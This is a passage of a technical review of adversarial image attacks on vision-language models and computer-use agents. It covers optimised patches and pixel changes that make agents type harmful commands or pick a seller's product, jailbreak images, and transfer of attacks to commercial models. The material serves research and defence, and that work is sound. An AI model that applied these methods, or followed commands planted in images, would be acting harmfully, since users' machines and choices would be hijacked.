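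Pictures optimised for either LLaVA or BLIP-2 never produced the fixed sentence on the other model. Bailey and colleagues then optimised one picture for both LLaVA and InstructBLIP by adding the two models' losses. It produced the sentence in 99.8 per cent of tests on LLaVA and 80.6 per cent on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2.

This failure is stronger evidence than a single failed attempt, because the researchers tried several settings and reported the picture with the lowest final loss on BLIP-2 itself, a choice that favours transfer. The loss on BLIP-2 did fall, from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If this is an average per token, as is usual, the typical probability of each correct token rose from under 1 per cent to at most 5 per cent. At 5 per cent per token, a twelve-token sentence has a probability of about 2 in 10,000 trillion. The picture may well have affected BLIP-2, but an exact-match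 test cannot detect a shift this small. The test used whole pictures optimised from a black or random start, so it does not directly show whether patches transfer.

### Getting a picture past the rest of the agent

In *Image Hijacks*, the optimised pixels went straight into the model, but a picture on someone's screen first passes through other software. Aichberger and colleagues worked with agents in Windows Agent Arena, a test environment with 154 computer tasks, and used Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision as the VLM. They placed the altered region either in the middle of a desktop background or in a post on the social network Bluesky. The region measured 1000×1000 pixels on the desktop (14 per cent of a 3239×2159 screenshot) and 900×900 in the post (12 per cent).

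The agent's screen parser marks what it finds with numbered boxes and writes a list for the VLM. Nobody can compute a gradient through this parser, so Aichberger and colleagues ran it first and optimised the pixels on the screenshot with the boxes already drawn. This works only if no box crosses the attacker's region, because its lines would cover the pattern, and if the altered pixels do not cause the parser to draw different boxes. When a box crossed the posted picture, they replaced the picture with another. They checked the parser's output at intervals and were ready to return to an earlier version if the output had changed, but never had to.

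After the parser, the agent shrinks the screenshot to fit the VLM. The researchers substituted a version of the resizing step that gradients can pass through, so that the optimisation accounted for the blending of neighbouring pixels. Lastly, an image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. A pattern computed with fractions would change slightly on being saved, so they rounded every value after each step. The whole problem is

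minimise over δ: L( f(text, q(s′ + δ)), y )

where δ consists of whole numbers, is zero outside the region and is at most 25 in size inside it. Here s′ is the screenshot with boxes, q the resizing, f the VLM and y the attacker's command. The text contains the user's request, the agent's standing instructions, its record of earlier actions and the parser's list, some 4,000 to 6,000 tokens in all.

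A limit of 25/255 is high for a change that people are supposed to overlook; 8/255 to 16/255 is more common. In the desktop setting, the researchers lowered the limit towards the corners of the region, which brought the average there down to about 3/255.

The experiments used two commands, one of 33 tokens that fills the computer's memory and one of 52 tokens that opens an explicit website. Optimisation stopped when every token of the command had a probability above 99 per cent. Five answers were then generated for each combination of prompt and screenshot, and only exact matches were counted.

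### From one screen to many

Aichberger and colleagues first optimised each picture for a single prompt and a single screenshot, which took at most 600 steps on the desktop and 3,000 in the social media post. They then optimised for all 144 combinations of 12 prompts and 12 screenshots, which took up to 20,000 and 28,000 steps respectively. The table gives success rates in per cent across both settings and both commands. In the left-hand column of results, the model always output its most probable token, and in the right-hand column it sampled tokens at random from its probabilities.

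| Test | Most probable token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| *Optimised for one combination* | | |
| The same prompt and screen | 100 | 100 |
| New prompts, same screen | 57–100 | 31–66 |
| Same prompt, new screens | 0 | 0 |
| *Optimised for 144 combinations* | | |
| New prompts and new screens | 100 | 75–90 |
| New prompts, new screens and a new parser | 40–98 | 24–71 |
| New screens after several steps of a task (social media only) | 42–67 | 38–45 |

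A pattern made for one screenshot often still worked when the user's request changed, but never when the screen changed. Because the altered picture was identical in both cases, its effect must have depended on the rest of the screenshot or on the parser's list, which also changes from screen to screen. Making the pattern with twelve screenshots instead of one was enough to remove this dependence, at least for other screenshots of the same kind.

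Those other screenshots were quite similar. On the desktop, the icons moved but never covered the region. On Bluesky, the other posts changed but the attacker's post was always first in the feed. The picture therefore stayed in exactly the same place, as Bailey and colleagues' fixed patches did. Scrolling down a little or shrinking the browser window would move or resize the picture, and the results don't show what would happen then.

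The new parser was a harder test, because it finds different elements and describes them in different words. Success rates varied widely, with no obvious pattern. The command that opens a website succeeded 98 per cent of the time in the social media post but only 40 per cent on the desktop. Aichberger and colleagues expect that optimising for several parsers would help, which seems likely because adding screenshots helped.

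For the last row of the table, the agent started from an empty desktop with the request to summarise the latest posts on Bluesky. It usually reached Bluesky in one to ten steps, but with fully random sampling it failed in four out of five attempts, even without an attack. Once it arrived, the researchers inserted the altered post. By then, the VLM's text input included a record of the earlier steps, which had not been part of the optimisation. Even on screenshots used in the optimisation, success with the website command fell from 100 to 61 per cent. The paper calls the attack robust to later steps, and it did remain dangerous, but on new screens it lost between a third and more than half of its success rate when the model chose its most probable tokens.

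### Three models and a fourth

The same approach worked across models as long as the image was optimised for each one. Meta released Llama 3.2 Vision in two sizes, with 11 and 90 billion parameters, each in a basic version and a version trained further to follow instructions. Aichberger and colleagues optimised a single desktop background for three of these four models, which took about 74,000 steps. On new prompts and screens, all three produced the memory-filling command every time when set to output the most probable tokens, and at least 93 per cent of the time when set to sample at random.

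The fourth model, the basic 90-billion version, never produced the command, though its probability rose slightly, much as the loss had improved on BLIP-2. Both results agree with a larger study by Schaeffer and colleagues in which adversarial images failed to transfer. The Llama result is more surprising because the background worked on the basic 11-billion model and the instruction-trained 90-billion model, so the optimisation had covered the fourth model's size and its type, but in separate models.

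### From a written command to a changed computer

Aichberger and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the VLM wrote the right command, assuming that the agent would then execute it. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) also examined what happened after the model wrote the command. They attacked agents built on five newer open models, including two from the Qwen3.5 series, with a 700×500-pixel picture in a fixed place on a web page. The picture would fill 17 per cent of a 1920×1080 screen. They allowed pixel changes of up to 32/255 and optimised a separate pattern for each model.

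The experiment combined 15 harmful goals, such as copying a private file or stopping a service, with two kinds of web page and four harmless user requests. This gave 120 cases per model and 600 in total. The models' output contained the full target string in 84.5 per cent of cases, the agent's software accepted the output as the intended action in 47.0 per cent, and the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted in 20.3 per cent.

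More than half of the accepted actions therefore achieved nothing, for example because the wrong window had the keyboard focus or the steps came in the wrong order. The earlier drop from 84.5 to 47.0 per cent probably reflects both the strictness of the software and a change in test conditions, since Liu and colleagues say they measured the first figure on stored screenshots and the others on running agents.

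The user requests also made the attack easier. All four required the agent to open a terminal, the window for typing commands, and so did every harmful goal. An agent asked to compare flight prices would have had to take the extra step of opening one. Still, one case in five ended with real damage to a test machine, and in some of these the agent ran the harmful command and then finished the user's task.

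### A product picture in an unknown slot

An attacker does not always need the model to output an exact string. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) studies agents that shop for a user. The attacker is a seller who uploads one product picture and wants the agent to choose that product. The shop shows five products in a grid, and the seller controls neither the product's position nor the competing products. The picture must still show the real product, so no pixel value may change by more than 8/255.

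The agent buys by clicking at certain coordinates, which depend on the slot, so there is no single correct output to optimise for. Seip and Hein optimised the language model's attention instead:

maximise over x′: average over slots, rival products, tokens t and heads h of log( Aₕ(t, P) / Aₕ(t, V) )

Here Aₕ(t, P) is the total attention weight from an output token t to the visual tokens of the seller's picture in head h, and Aₕ(t, V) is the weight on the whole screenshot. The ratio approaches 1 when nearly all the attention to the screenshot falls on the seller's picture. They included only the output tokens and attention heads that place substantial weight on the screenshot.

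The agents chose the altered product in 83.7 per cent of tests on average, compared with 20 per cent for the original picture, the rate expected by chance among five products. With Qwen3-VL, in one setting where the agent writes out its reasoning before acting, the attack reached 93.3 per cent. An attack with the same limit that directly optimised the model's written output reached 60.2 per cent.

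The objective does not specify which product to buy, yet the choice shifted with the attention. This is stronger evidence than OpenVLA's attention maps that a region can influence the output through attention inside the language model, although the altered pixels may also affect the output in other ways.

Seip and Hein report that the attack also worked on versions of the attacked models that others had trained further. The memory-filling attack failed on the fourth Llama model, although further training is also what separates the two 90-billion versions. The two results are compatible because the attacks have very different goals. A change that makes one of five products more attractive can lose some of its strength in a related model and still decide the choice, but the memory-filling attack fails unless the agent writes a whole 33-token command correctly. The agents in the shop also began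 with a one-in-five chance of choosing the seller's product, whereas an agent has practically no chance of writing the memory-filling command by accident.

### A sticker, an X and a few squares

Other experiments restrict the pixels in ways that no social network or shop would, which helps to separate the effect of area from that of arrangement. The simplest case is NVIDIA's sticker on the traffic-light photograph. It was probably so brittle because NVIDIA optimised it for one photograph, one prompt and one position on the three-billion-parameter version of PaliGemma 2. Aichberger and colleagues' single-screenshot patterns also failed on every new screen. Averaging over random shifts should help, but Bailey and colleagues' moving patches suggest that a shift-tolerant patch may have to be several times larger.

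In *XSPA*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2026) changed only the pixels along two thin lines that run across the picture and form an X. The X contained 1,532 pixels, or 1.04 per cent of a 384×384 picture, and each colour value could change by up to a quarter of its range. They optimised the changes with full access to a CLIP encoder, which they used to sort pictures into categories. In the main comparison on 300 photographs, its accuracy fell from 97 to 30 per cent.

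The X, which covered 1,532 pixels, made the encoder assign the attacker's category in 83.4 per cent of cases. When the researchers instead chose the 1,532 pixels to which the encoder was most sensitive, wherever they lay, the rate rose to 94.4 per cent. An attacker with a poster or a posted picture has even less choice of pixels than the X allows, because all the pixels lie in one place.

Hu and colleagues also gave the altered pictures to six complete VLMs. The captions became less accurate, as scored by GPT-4. The average score fell from 78.6 to 46.4 out of 100 on LLaVA-1.5, and from 70.2 to 11.6 on OpenFlamingo. A second judge model gave rather different scores for the same captions, so these numbers are rough, and Hu and colleagues treat them as secondary evidence.

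The results for targeted changes are clearer. The encoder assigned the attacker's category to 177 of 214 suitable pictures, but none of BLIP-2's captions mentioned that category. LLaVA-1.6 gave at least one of the attacker's intended answers in nine cases. Zini and colleagues found a similar gap between disrupting the output and controlling its content when they added noise to the whole picture. The X faced an additional obstacle because the attack had no access to the VLMs that wrote the captions.

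An attacker with full access to the captioning model can determine the content of the caption by changing about the same number of pixels. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) adapted Fu and colleagues' attack on classifiers to BLIP, an older captioning model that also takes 384×384 pictures. The attack picks the few 16×16-pixel encoder squares that receive the most attention across a set of photographs. It then computes one pattern for those squares that should make the model caption any picture with a chosen object, such as a balloon or a cake. On 50 new photographs, the attack succeeded on average in 52 per cent of cases with three squares, 84 per cent with five and 94 per cent with seven. Seven squares contain 1,792 pixels, or 1.2 per cent of the picture.

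Parekh also tried scattering the changed pixels over the picture, which was much less efficient. For "balloon", 30,000 scattered pixels (20 per cent of the picture) succeeded in 76 per cent of cases, about the same as three complete squares with 768 pixels (78 per cent). Fu and colleagues found the opposite for the classifier DeiT-S, where scattered pixels did slightly more damage than the same number in one square. However, their attack computed a new pattern for each photograph, while Parekh's pattern had to work on all of them. A plausible explanation is that a strong change to a complete square can hide the part of the photograph beneath it and so have a similar effect on every picture, whereas scattered pixels leave most of each square unchanged. If so, a compact region is better for an attacker who does not know the host image in advance, although Parekh's squares could still lie in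 several parts of the picture.

### Regions compared with full images

Bailey and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of how much each attack could change the picture. Averaged over all the colour values in the picture, the permitted change was 1.6 per cent of the colour range for a full-image limit of 4/255, 7.2 per cent for the fixed 60×60 patch and 51 per cent for the moving 160×160 patch. All three produced the fixed sentence at least 94 per cent of the time. By this measure, confining the change to one region is inefficient, and requiring the patch to work at many positions makes it much less efficient. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern in classifier tests that divided a fixed amount of change among several squares.

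But an attacker who controls a region does not choose between these options, and the attack can work with limits on the region's colours. In Aichberger and colleagues' screenshots, the same average was 1.2 per cent for the social media post and only 0.15 per cent for the desktop background. The second figure is below the 0.8 per cent (2/255) at which full-image attacks failed on LLaVA. A faint change in a seventh of the screen can therefore be enough, although the comparison does not prove that regions can be more efficient, because the models, resolutions and commands all differ.

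How much an unknown position hinders the attack also depends on how many positions are possible. Seip and Hein's picture had to work in only five slots of a familiar page, and it only had to influence a choice among five products. Under those conditions, a faint change to a single product picture was enough. Bailey and colleagues' patches could land anywhere and had to produce an exact sentence, and a patch covering half the picture was barely enough. No experiment has separated the effect of placement from that of the required output by running both tasks with both kinds of placement.

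Optimising the patterns on more varied examples made them more general, but mainly in the respects that were varied. Patterns optimised on thousands of prompts worked on new prompts, and those optimised on 12 screenshots worked on new screenshots. More variety also required more computation. For the desktop background, the number of steps rose from 600 for one combination to 20,000 for 144 combinations, and to 74,000 with three models. However, patterns optimised on two models did not work on a third, and those optimised on three did not work on a fourth. This may be because 12 screenshots from one computer represent the next screenshot fairly well, whereas two or three models are a tiny sample of the ways a VLM can process a picture.

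Nearly all the high success rates for chosen outputs come from attackers who had the target model's weights. Aichberger and colleagues also needed the agent's standing instructions and a working copy of its software. For models available only as a service, these rates are at best an upper limit. They apply more directly to agents built on downloadable models such as Qwen3-VL, whose licence permits commercial use. Seip and Hein point out that companies already build products on such models, and an attacker can download the same weights.

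## Transfer tests between general-purpose models

Attackers usually have no access to a commercial VLM's weights, so the white-box success rates matter to them only if a picture optimised on one model also misleads another. Most tests of this have used full-image perturbations, which give the attacker more freedom than any patch. If a picture with no limits on its pixels fails to transfer, a patch made by the same method will probably fail too. The patch might still transfer if having fewer pixels to adjust forces the optimiser to rely on features that several models share.

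### More than forty models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and evaluated more than 40 open VLMs. Most came from Prismatic, a suite that combines a few vision encoders and language models in many ways, so that researchers can change one part at a time. The pictures were meant to make a model give useful answers to harmful requests. Only the transfer results matter here, but the goal affects how difficult transfer is, because the picture has to change the model's response to a whole class of prompts, including new ones. The objective adds up the losses over all prompts n and all attacked models k:

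minimise over x: − Σₖ Σₙ log pₖ( yₙ | qₙ, x )

Here x is the picture, qₙ is a request, yₙ is the answer the attacker wants, and pₖ is the probability that model k gives that answer. The researchers measured this loss on other models and also had Claude 3 Opus rate how fully the answers contained what the attacker wanted. Both measures can detect a partial effect, unlike the exact-match test that Bailey and colleagues' pictures failed on BLIP-2.

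Researchers attacked 30 models one at a time. Each picture worked on the model it was made for but had little or no effect on the others. Sharing a vision encoder or a language model made no difference, and neither did safety training of the language model.

The researchers then optimised one picture for eight models at once, and repeated this with three different groups of eight. Each picture worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it. Optimising for eight models took about as many steps as optimising for one, which suggests that individual models don't constrain the picture much.

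Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the optimiser has too many pictures to choose from. The number of possible 512×512 pictures has about 1.9 million digits, while the number of possible 20-token text strings has about 100. The optimiser may therefore be able to find a picture that affects each of eight models separately, without exploiting anything they have in common. If this is right, confining the optimiser to a 60×60 patch doesn't restrict it much, since the number of possible patches still has about 26,000 digits. But this remains a conjecture, because nobody knows what share of those pictures or patches affects any given model.

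### Close relatives

Attacks did transfer between nearly identical models. In one test, four VLMs started from the same weights, including the same random values in the network that connects the encoder to the language model. One model trained on a standard dataset, and the other three trained on the same data plus more. A picture made to attack the first model raised the rating of the others' answers from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with about 87.5 per cent for the first model.

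In another test, the researchers made an adversarial picture for a model after one pass through its training data and tried it on later versions of the same model. Ordinary further training removed most of the effect. After three passes, the rating was about 40 per cent, compared with 30 per cent without an attack.

The picture did not transfer at all to a related model trained in two stages. The first stage trained the connecting network while the language model stayed fixed, and the second trained both together. This model had the same encoder and original language model as the surrogate. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way visual information enters the language model plays a critical part in transfer.

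Larger groups helped when they were made up of such related models. With eight of them as surrogates, the picture brought the rating on a ninth close to the maximum, except when the ninth was the two-stage model. This could matter for companies that fine-tune an open model for their products, because an attacker can download the original and perhaps several models derived from it.

Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly do not claim that transferable attacks are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated optimisation, and they think a different method might have changed the result.

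### Over 90 per cent on commercial models

A different method did produce transfer, although it also had a different goal. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, wanted commercial models to describe one photograph as if it were another. Their method, M-Attack, uses no language model in its objective:

maximise over δ: average over k of cos( Eₖ(c(x + δ)), Eₖ(c′(z)) ), with every |δ| ≤ ε

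Here x is the photograph to be altered and z is the photograph whose content the target should report. Eₖ is one of three versions of CLIP, and cos measures how closely the two resulting vectors point in the same direction. The functions c and c′ cut a random section out of each photograph and enlarge it to full size. The method picks new sections at every step, so any large part of the altered photograph has to resemble the content of z by itself.

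Li and colleagues added this cropping after examining pictures from earlier failed attacks. The noise in those pictures was spread almost evenly and had little recognisable structure. Commercial models often ignored it or described the picture as blurry or abstract. With cropping, the noise contains visible details of the target's objects.

When the researchers left out the cropping, the altered photograph as a whole matched the target photograph more closely, but most attacks on the commercial models failed. The optimiser had apparently produced features that worked on the surrogates but had little effect on other models.

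The table gives the results, in per cent, for 100 photographs with a limit of 16/255. For the first column, the target model described both the altered photograph and the target photograph, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.3 counted as success. The other columns show how well the description of the altered photograph matched keywords that people had assigned to the target photograph.

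| Target model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | More than half the keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 82 | 54 | 13 |
| GPT-4.5 | 95 | 82 | 53 | 15 |
| o1 | 94 | 83 | 67 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78 | 75 | 53 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 31 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 30 | 16 | 3 |

Chance agreement cannot explain the high rates, although the comparison has no row for unaltered photographs. Chance agreement is probably no higher than the rates for an older attack that matched whole photographs on a single CLIP encoder, which were at most 2 per cent by the similarity criterion and at most 9 per cent for a single keyword.

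M-Attack's success rate depended heavily on the strength of the noise. At 8/255, the attack still succeeded in 82 per cent of cases on GPT-4o, but in 46 per cent on Gemini 2.0 and 5 per cent on Claude 3.5. At 4/255, the rates were 26, 11 and 1 per cent.

These figures are for models from early 2025 or earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones, and results varied widely between companies, so the 95 per cent figure may not apply to GPT-6 Astra or any other current model.

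### Different questions, different success rates

Li and colleagues' attack is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' failures because the attacks had different goals. M-Attack only has to make a model misidentify what a photograph shows. The model then answers the user's question in its usual way, but based on the wrong content. Schaeffer and colleagues' pictures had to change how the model responds and work for many prompts, while M-Attack computes new noise for each photograph.

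The success criterion accounts for part of the contrast as well. On the judge's scale, a similarity of 0.3 to 0.5 means that two descriptions share a general theme but differ in what they describe. Li and colleagues also tested 1,000 photographs and reported the success rates, in per cent, at several thresholds:

| Minimum similarity | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8 | 76.3 | 19.4 |
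| 0.5 | 61.4 | 44.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.7 | 39.9 | 28.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

A rating of 0.9 requires nearly the same meaning, which is still much looser than the exact wording that agent software may need. On GPT-4o, the attack's measured success rate is about fifteen times as high at the lowest threshold as at the highest. At 0.7, GPT-4o described the same main subject as in the target photograph about 40 per cent of the time, which is still impressive for an attack that never queried the model.

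Counting every changed answer as a success would be even looser. A transfer study that used this criterion would count Liu and Lao's faint noise in *VisInject* as a success, although the attacker's chosen content almost never appeared in the answers. M-Attack's lowest threshold avoids this problem because it requires some resemblance to the chosen photograph.

### Inputs and internal representations

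Adversarial pictures often transfer between image classifiers, and adversarial text often transfers between language models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why pictures that control one VLM's responses usually don't transfer to other VLMs. They distinguished attacks on a model's input from attacks on the vectors the model computes from that input. An input has much the same meaning across models, but each model may arrange its internal vectors in its own way.

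They illustrate this with two simple networks. The first computes a score f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal vector for the input x and w is a set of fixed weights. The second holds the same information in different coordinates:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x),  w̃ = Qᵀw

The matrix Q converts between the two networks' coordinates and cancels out when the second network computes its score, so w̃·φ̃(x) = w·φ(x) for every input. Any change to the input therefore changes both scores equally. If the attacker instead adds the same vector d to each network's internal representation, the first score changes by w·d and the second by w·(Qd), which are generally different.

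If Q is a random rotation and d is the best attack of its size on the first network, the effect of d on the second network, as a fraction of its effect on the first, is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. This fraction averages zero, and its typical size is about √(2/(πH)), where H is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the effect on the second network would typically be about 1.2 per cent of the effect on the first, and it would be in the wrong direction half of the time.

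The example assumes that the networks agree on every possible input, including adversarial ones, so it already assumes that input attacks transfer. Two real networks may agree on ordinary photographs and still respond differently to an adversarial image. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, and their experiments matter more than the proof.

One experiment used ten image classifiers with the same architecture, trained from different random starting points. Pixel changes optimised on some of the classifiers worked almost as well on the others. Changes to internal vectors worked on the classifiers under attack but rarely on the others, although changes to the earliest layer transferred slightly better.

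Similarly, in language models, attacks that inserted optimised vectors directly into one model generally failed on independently developed models, but often worked across versions that the researchers had made by further training a single Llama model. The internal vectors of those versions had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the real input to the language model inside a VLM, and that a picture acts more like a change to the model's internal vectors. So although a picture is an input to the VLM, the theory does not group attacks on its pixels with the input attacks that transfer. They compared the visual tokens of several VLMs after the connecting network and found no two models that arranged them similarly. When they bypassed the encoder and the connecting network and optimised visual token vectors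 directly against the language model, the attack transferred. This suggests that the connecting network is the main obstacle to transfer.

That account fits Schaeffer and colleagues' results well. It explains why a shared encoder was not enough for transfer, why models with the same starting weights were partly vulnerable, and why training the connecting network differently stopped transfer. This fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because the explanation came after the results and the two papers share authors.

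M-Attack is harder for the theory to explain, because it alters a picture and still worked on GPT-4o. If pictures always acted like changes to internal vectors, it should have failed. The theory can explain this if transfer depends on whether an attack uses features that many models recognise or features peculiar to one model, whatever the type of input. Models trained on similar pictures learn to recognise a dog or a cake, even if each represents it differently inside. M-Attack pushes the photograph towards such content, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues' optimiser could use any quirk of one model's visual tokens that made the wanted answer more likely.

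Some experimental details support this reading. M-Attack's successful noise contains visible parts of objects, much as Bailey and colleagues' moving patches contained readable words. In both cases, a harder requirement seems to have forced the optimiser towards patterns with a more widely shared meaning. The M-Attack noise that matched best on the surrogates also transferred worst. But the theory doesn't explain why M-Attack worked three times as often on GPT-4o as on Claude 3.5.

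### Whether a shared encoder is enough

If the surrogate and target models share an encoder, it converts the altered picture into the same wrong vectors in both. Whether this helps the attacker depends on what they want the target to do with those vectors.

Zini and colleagues, knowing only the target model's encoder, nearly always disrupted its description of a picture but controlled the description's content much less often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to make models adopt a chosen way of responding and found no measurable benefit from a shared encoder. The encoder alone seems to help less when the attack depends more on how the language model uses the visual tokens.

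The commercial results are difficult to attribute to shared encoders because the companies do not disclose which ones they use. Li and colleagues also tested the attack with fewer surrogates. Removing one CLIP version lowered the success rate on Claude 3.5 from 26 to 3 per cent but had almost no effect on GPT-4o. Removing a different version lowered the rate on GPT-4o from 95 to 66 per cent and on Gemini 2.0 from 78 to 39 per cent. These differences may mean that each target has more in common with some surrogates than with others, but the similarity could come from the training data or the size of the squares into which the encoder divides an image as easily as from a shared encoder.

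The attack worked about as well on reasoning models as on other models from the same company. Its success rate was 95 per cent on GPT-4o and 94 per cent on the reasoning model o1. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was 37 per cent, and 35 per cent on the version that reasons before answering. Li and colleagues suggest that the models in each pair share vision components and that the reasoning takes place only in text, after the model has misread the picture.

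### A patch made from answers alone

*Pandora's Box* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) confined the attacker to a square patch, whereas none of these transfer tests restricted the attack to one region. Its attacker sees only the model's written answers and has no access to weights, probabilities or a surrogate model. The targets were LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2.

The patch had to work on many pictures and for three kinds of task: naming the main subject, writing a caption and answering questions. With g as a small network that turns a sentence into a vector, the objective is

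minimise over p: average over x, q of [ 1 − cos( g(f(x′, q)), g(y*) ) ]

where x′ is the host image x with patch p in place, q the prompt, f the VLM and y* the text the attacker wants. In most experiments, y* was the single word "Unknown".

The attacker has no gradient, so the method first tries random positions and patterns and keeps the combination whose answers come closest to the target text y*. It then makes small random changes to the patch, checks whether the answers are close enough to y*, and moves the patch towards the changes that helped, giving more weight to those that helped most. On LLaVA, the similarity to the target text was 0.837 with the full method, 0.696 without this weighting, and 0.459 for pictures without a patch.

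The patch measured 64×64 pixels, which is 3.6 per cent of a 336×336 picture or 8.2 per cent of a 224×224 one. A 32×32 patch, with a quarter of the area, still reached 0.744. The patch stayed in the same position on every picture, so the experiments do not show how moving it would affect the results.

Each patch took up to 70,000 queries. Sending that many similar pictures to a commercial service would be expensive and might attract attention. All four targets are open models that the researchers could query freely on their own hardware, although the paper describes them as real-world models.

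Liu, Yang and colleagues also tried each patch on the other three models. The table gives the average similarity between the answers and "Unknown", where 1 means identical in meaning. The pictures came from the image generator DALL-E 3.

| Patch made on | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | Flamingo | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.459 | 0.445 | 0.460 | 0.419 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.836 | 0.680 | 0.718 | 0.716 |
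| MiniGPT-4 | 0.728 | 0.838 | 0.705 | 0.724 |
| Flamingo | 0.708 | 0.737 | 0.844 | 0.725 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.673 | 0.722 | 0.710 | 0.824 |

When a patch was tested on a model it was not made for, it raised similarity by 57 to 76 per cent as much as a patch made for that model. This is far more transfer than Schaeffer and colleagues found with whole pictures. Patches did not clearly transfer better between models with the same encoder. MiniGPT-4 uses BLIP-2's encoder, but the patch made for Flamingo worked slightly better on each of these two models than the patch made for the other.

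### What the similarity scores can hide

The score of 0.716 for LLaVA's patch on BLIP-2 is an average similarity, not an attack success rate. It could mean that about half the answers were exactly "Unknown" and the rest had not changed, or that every answer had become somewhat vaguer. The second result would be disruption, even though the researchers describe the attack as targeted.

The choice of target text makes this problem worse. A model that can't interpret a damaged picture may well answer that something is unknown, so a patch could move the output closer to the target merely by damaging the picture. The tables include unaltered pictures and a weaker version of the optimisation, but no random pattern in the same position. That control would show how much of the increase comes from covering part of the picture with something strange.

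Results with other target texts suggest that the method can do more than confuse a model. On LLaVA, patches reached a similarity of 0.852 for "A photo of a cat" and 0.716 for a hostile sentence about people, neither of which a confused model would be likely to produce. But these were direct attacks on LLaVA, while the transfer tests used the target "Unknown", so it is still unknown whether a cat patch made on LLaVA would also make BLIP-2 report a cat.

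Such a test would also need a control like Brown and colleagues' toaster photograph, because a VLM's output might also mention a cat if a small photograph of one were pasted in the corner. An optimised patch is interesting only if it works better than that photograph, or if it causes the output to deny that other things in the scene are there.

### Worse transfer to other pictures than to other models

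Liu, Yang and colleagues also moved patches between sets of pictures while keeping the model the same. They used the DALL-E 3 pictures, everyday photographs from MS-COCO, and photographs with questions from VQAv2. On LLaVA, patches made on one set and tested on another averaged 0.65, compared with 0.71 when the pictures stayed the same and the model changed. Individual scores ranged from 0.587 to 0.703 across sets of pictures and from 0.673 to 0.737 across models.

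Surprisingly, patches transferred better between models than between sets of photographs. The researchers attribute this to differences between the sets, but the scores don't fit that explanation well. VQAv2 takes its photographs from MS-COCO, yet the patch made on MS-COCO had its lowest score on VQAv2. The patch made on VQAv2 scored 0.703 on MS-COCO, the highest score of any transfer between sets. The prompts or the patch's chosen position may have mattered more than how the pictures looked.

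Increasing the number of pictures used to make the patch from 100 to 500 raised the similarity on LLaVA from 0.756 to 0.837. Using all three kinds of task instead of one raised it from 0.733 to 0.837, so variety helped here as it had with Aichberger and colleagues' screenshots. New host images may therefore be as serious an obstacle as a new model for an attacker with a universal patch, at least when the goal is as loose as a resemblance to "Unknown".

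### Patches that blend in and textures that cover everything

A later attack also relies on the target's answers alone but tries to make the patch less conspicuous. Liu, Chen and Hu, in *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models*, start with a picture of a real object and adjust it to resemble its surroundings. One part of the objective rewards statistical similarity between the patch and the neighbouring regions. Another compares the fine and coarse patterns in the patch with those in the host image. The remaining part rewards similarity to the target text twice:

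minimise over p: 2 − cos( g(f(x′, q)), g(y*) ) − cos( g(f(T(x′), q)), g(y*) )

The transformation T imitates changes in lighting and movement of the patch and camera, so the patch has to work both in the original picture and after realistic distortion. This approach adapts Athalye and colleagues' averaging method to a model that the attacker can only query.

With "I don't know" as the target text, the method's similarity scores ranged from 0.859 to 0.895 for the same four models on three sets of pictures, compared with 0.596 to 0.850 for three earlier attacks. These were direct attacks, in which the method queries its target while adjusting the patch, so the scores do not measure whether the patch works on another model. They show that an attacker without the weights does not need transfer if they can query the target enough times.

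The main comparison has no scores for unaltered pictures or random patches, and "I don't know" is as vague a target as "Unknown". The patch must also blend in, so an attacker has to know roughly what will surround it. Someone who posts a picture may know this, but someone who puts a sticker on a moving object does not.

*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, 2026) describes a universal attack based on textures. It tiles a small pattern across the whole picture, with a limit on the change to each colour value, which makes it a full-image perturbation. The attack also adds an optimised vector to the numbers that represent the user's prompt. Someone who controls a poster or a posted picture cannot alter the whole picture the model receives or add this vector. An outsider who can only send pictures and words to a commercial service cannot add the vector either.

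On MS-COCO photographs, similarity to the target text rose from 0.356 to 0.883 on LLaVA and from 0.412 to 0.894 on MiniGPT-4. For LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2, the full attack scores exactly 0.050 more than one comparison method and exactly 0.080 more than another in all four tasks. Separate measurements rarely differ by the same amount to three decimal places across twelve combinations of model and task, so the results need independent confirmation.

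### Transfer by outcome and relationship

The table arranges the main results by the attacker's goal and how closely the surrogate was related to the target. The percentages and similarity scores are not comparable because each study used its own criterion. A dash marks a combination that none of these studies measured.

| Relationship between surrogate and target | Disruption, or a vague target text | Targeted change of content | Chosen way of responding, or exact string |
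|---|---|---|---|
| Same starting weights, different later training | – | Seip and Hein's altered product picture still worked (region) | Schaeffer and colleagues: rating rose from about 15 to 40–60% with extra training data; no transfer to the two-stage model (full image). Aichberger and colleagues: 0% on the fourth Llama model (region) |
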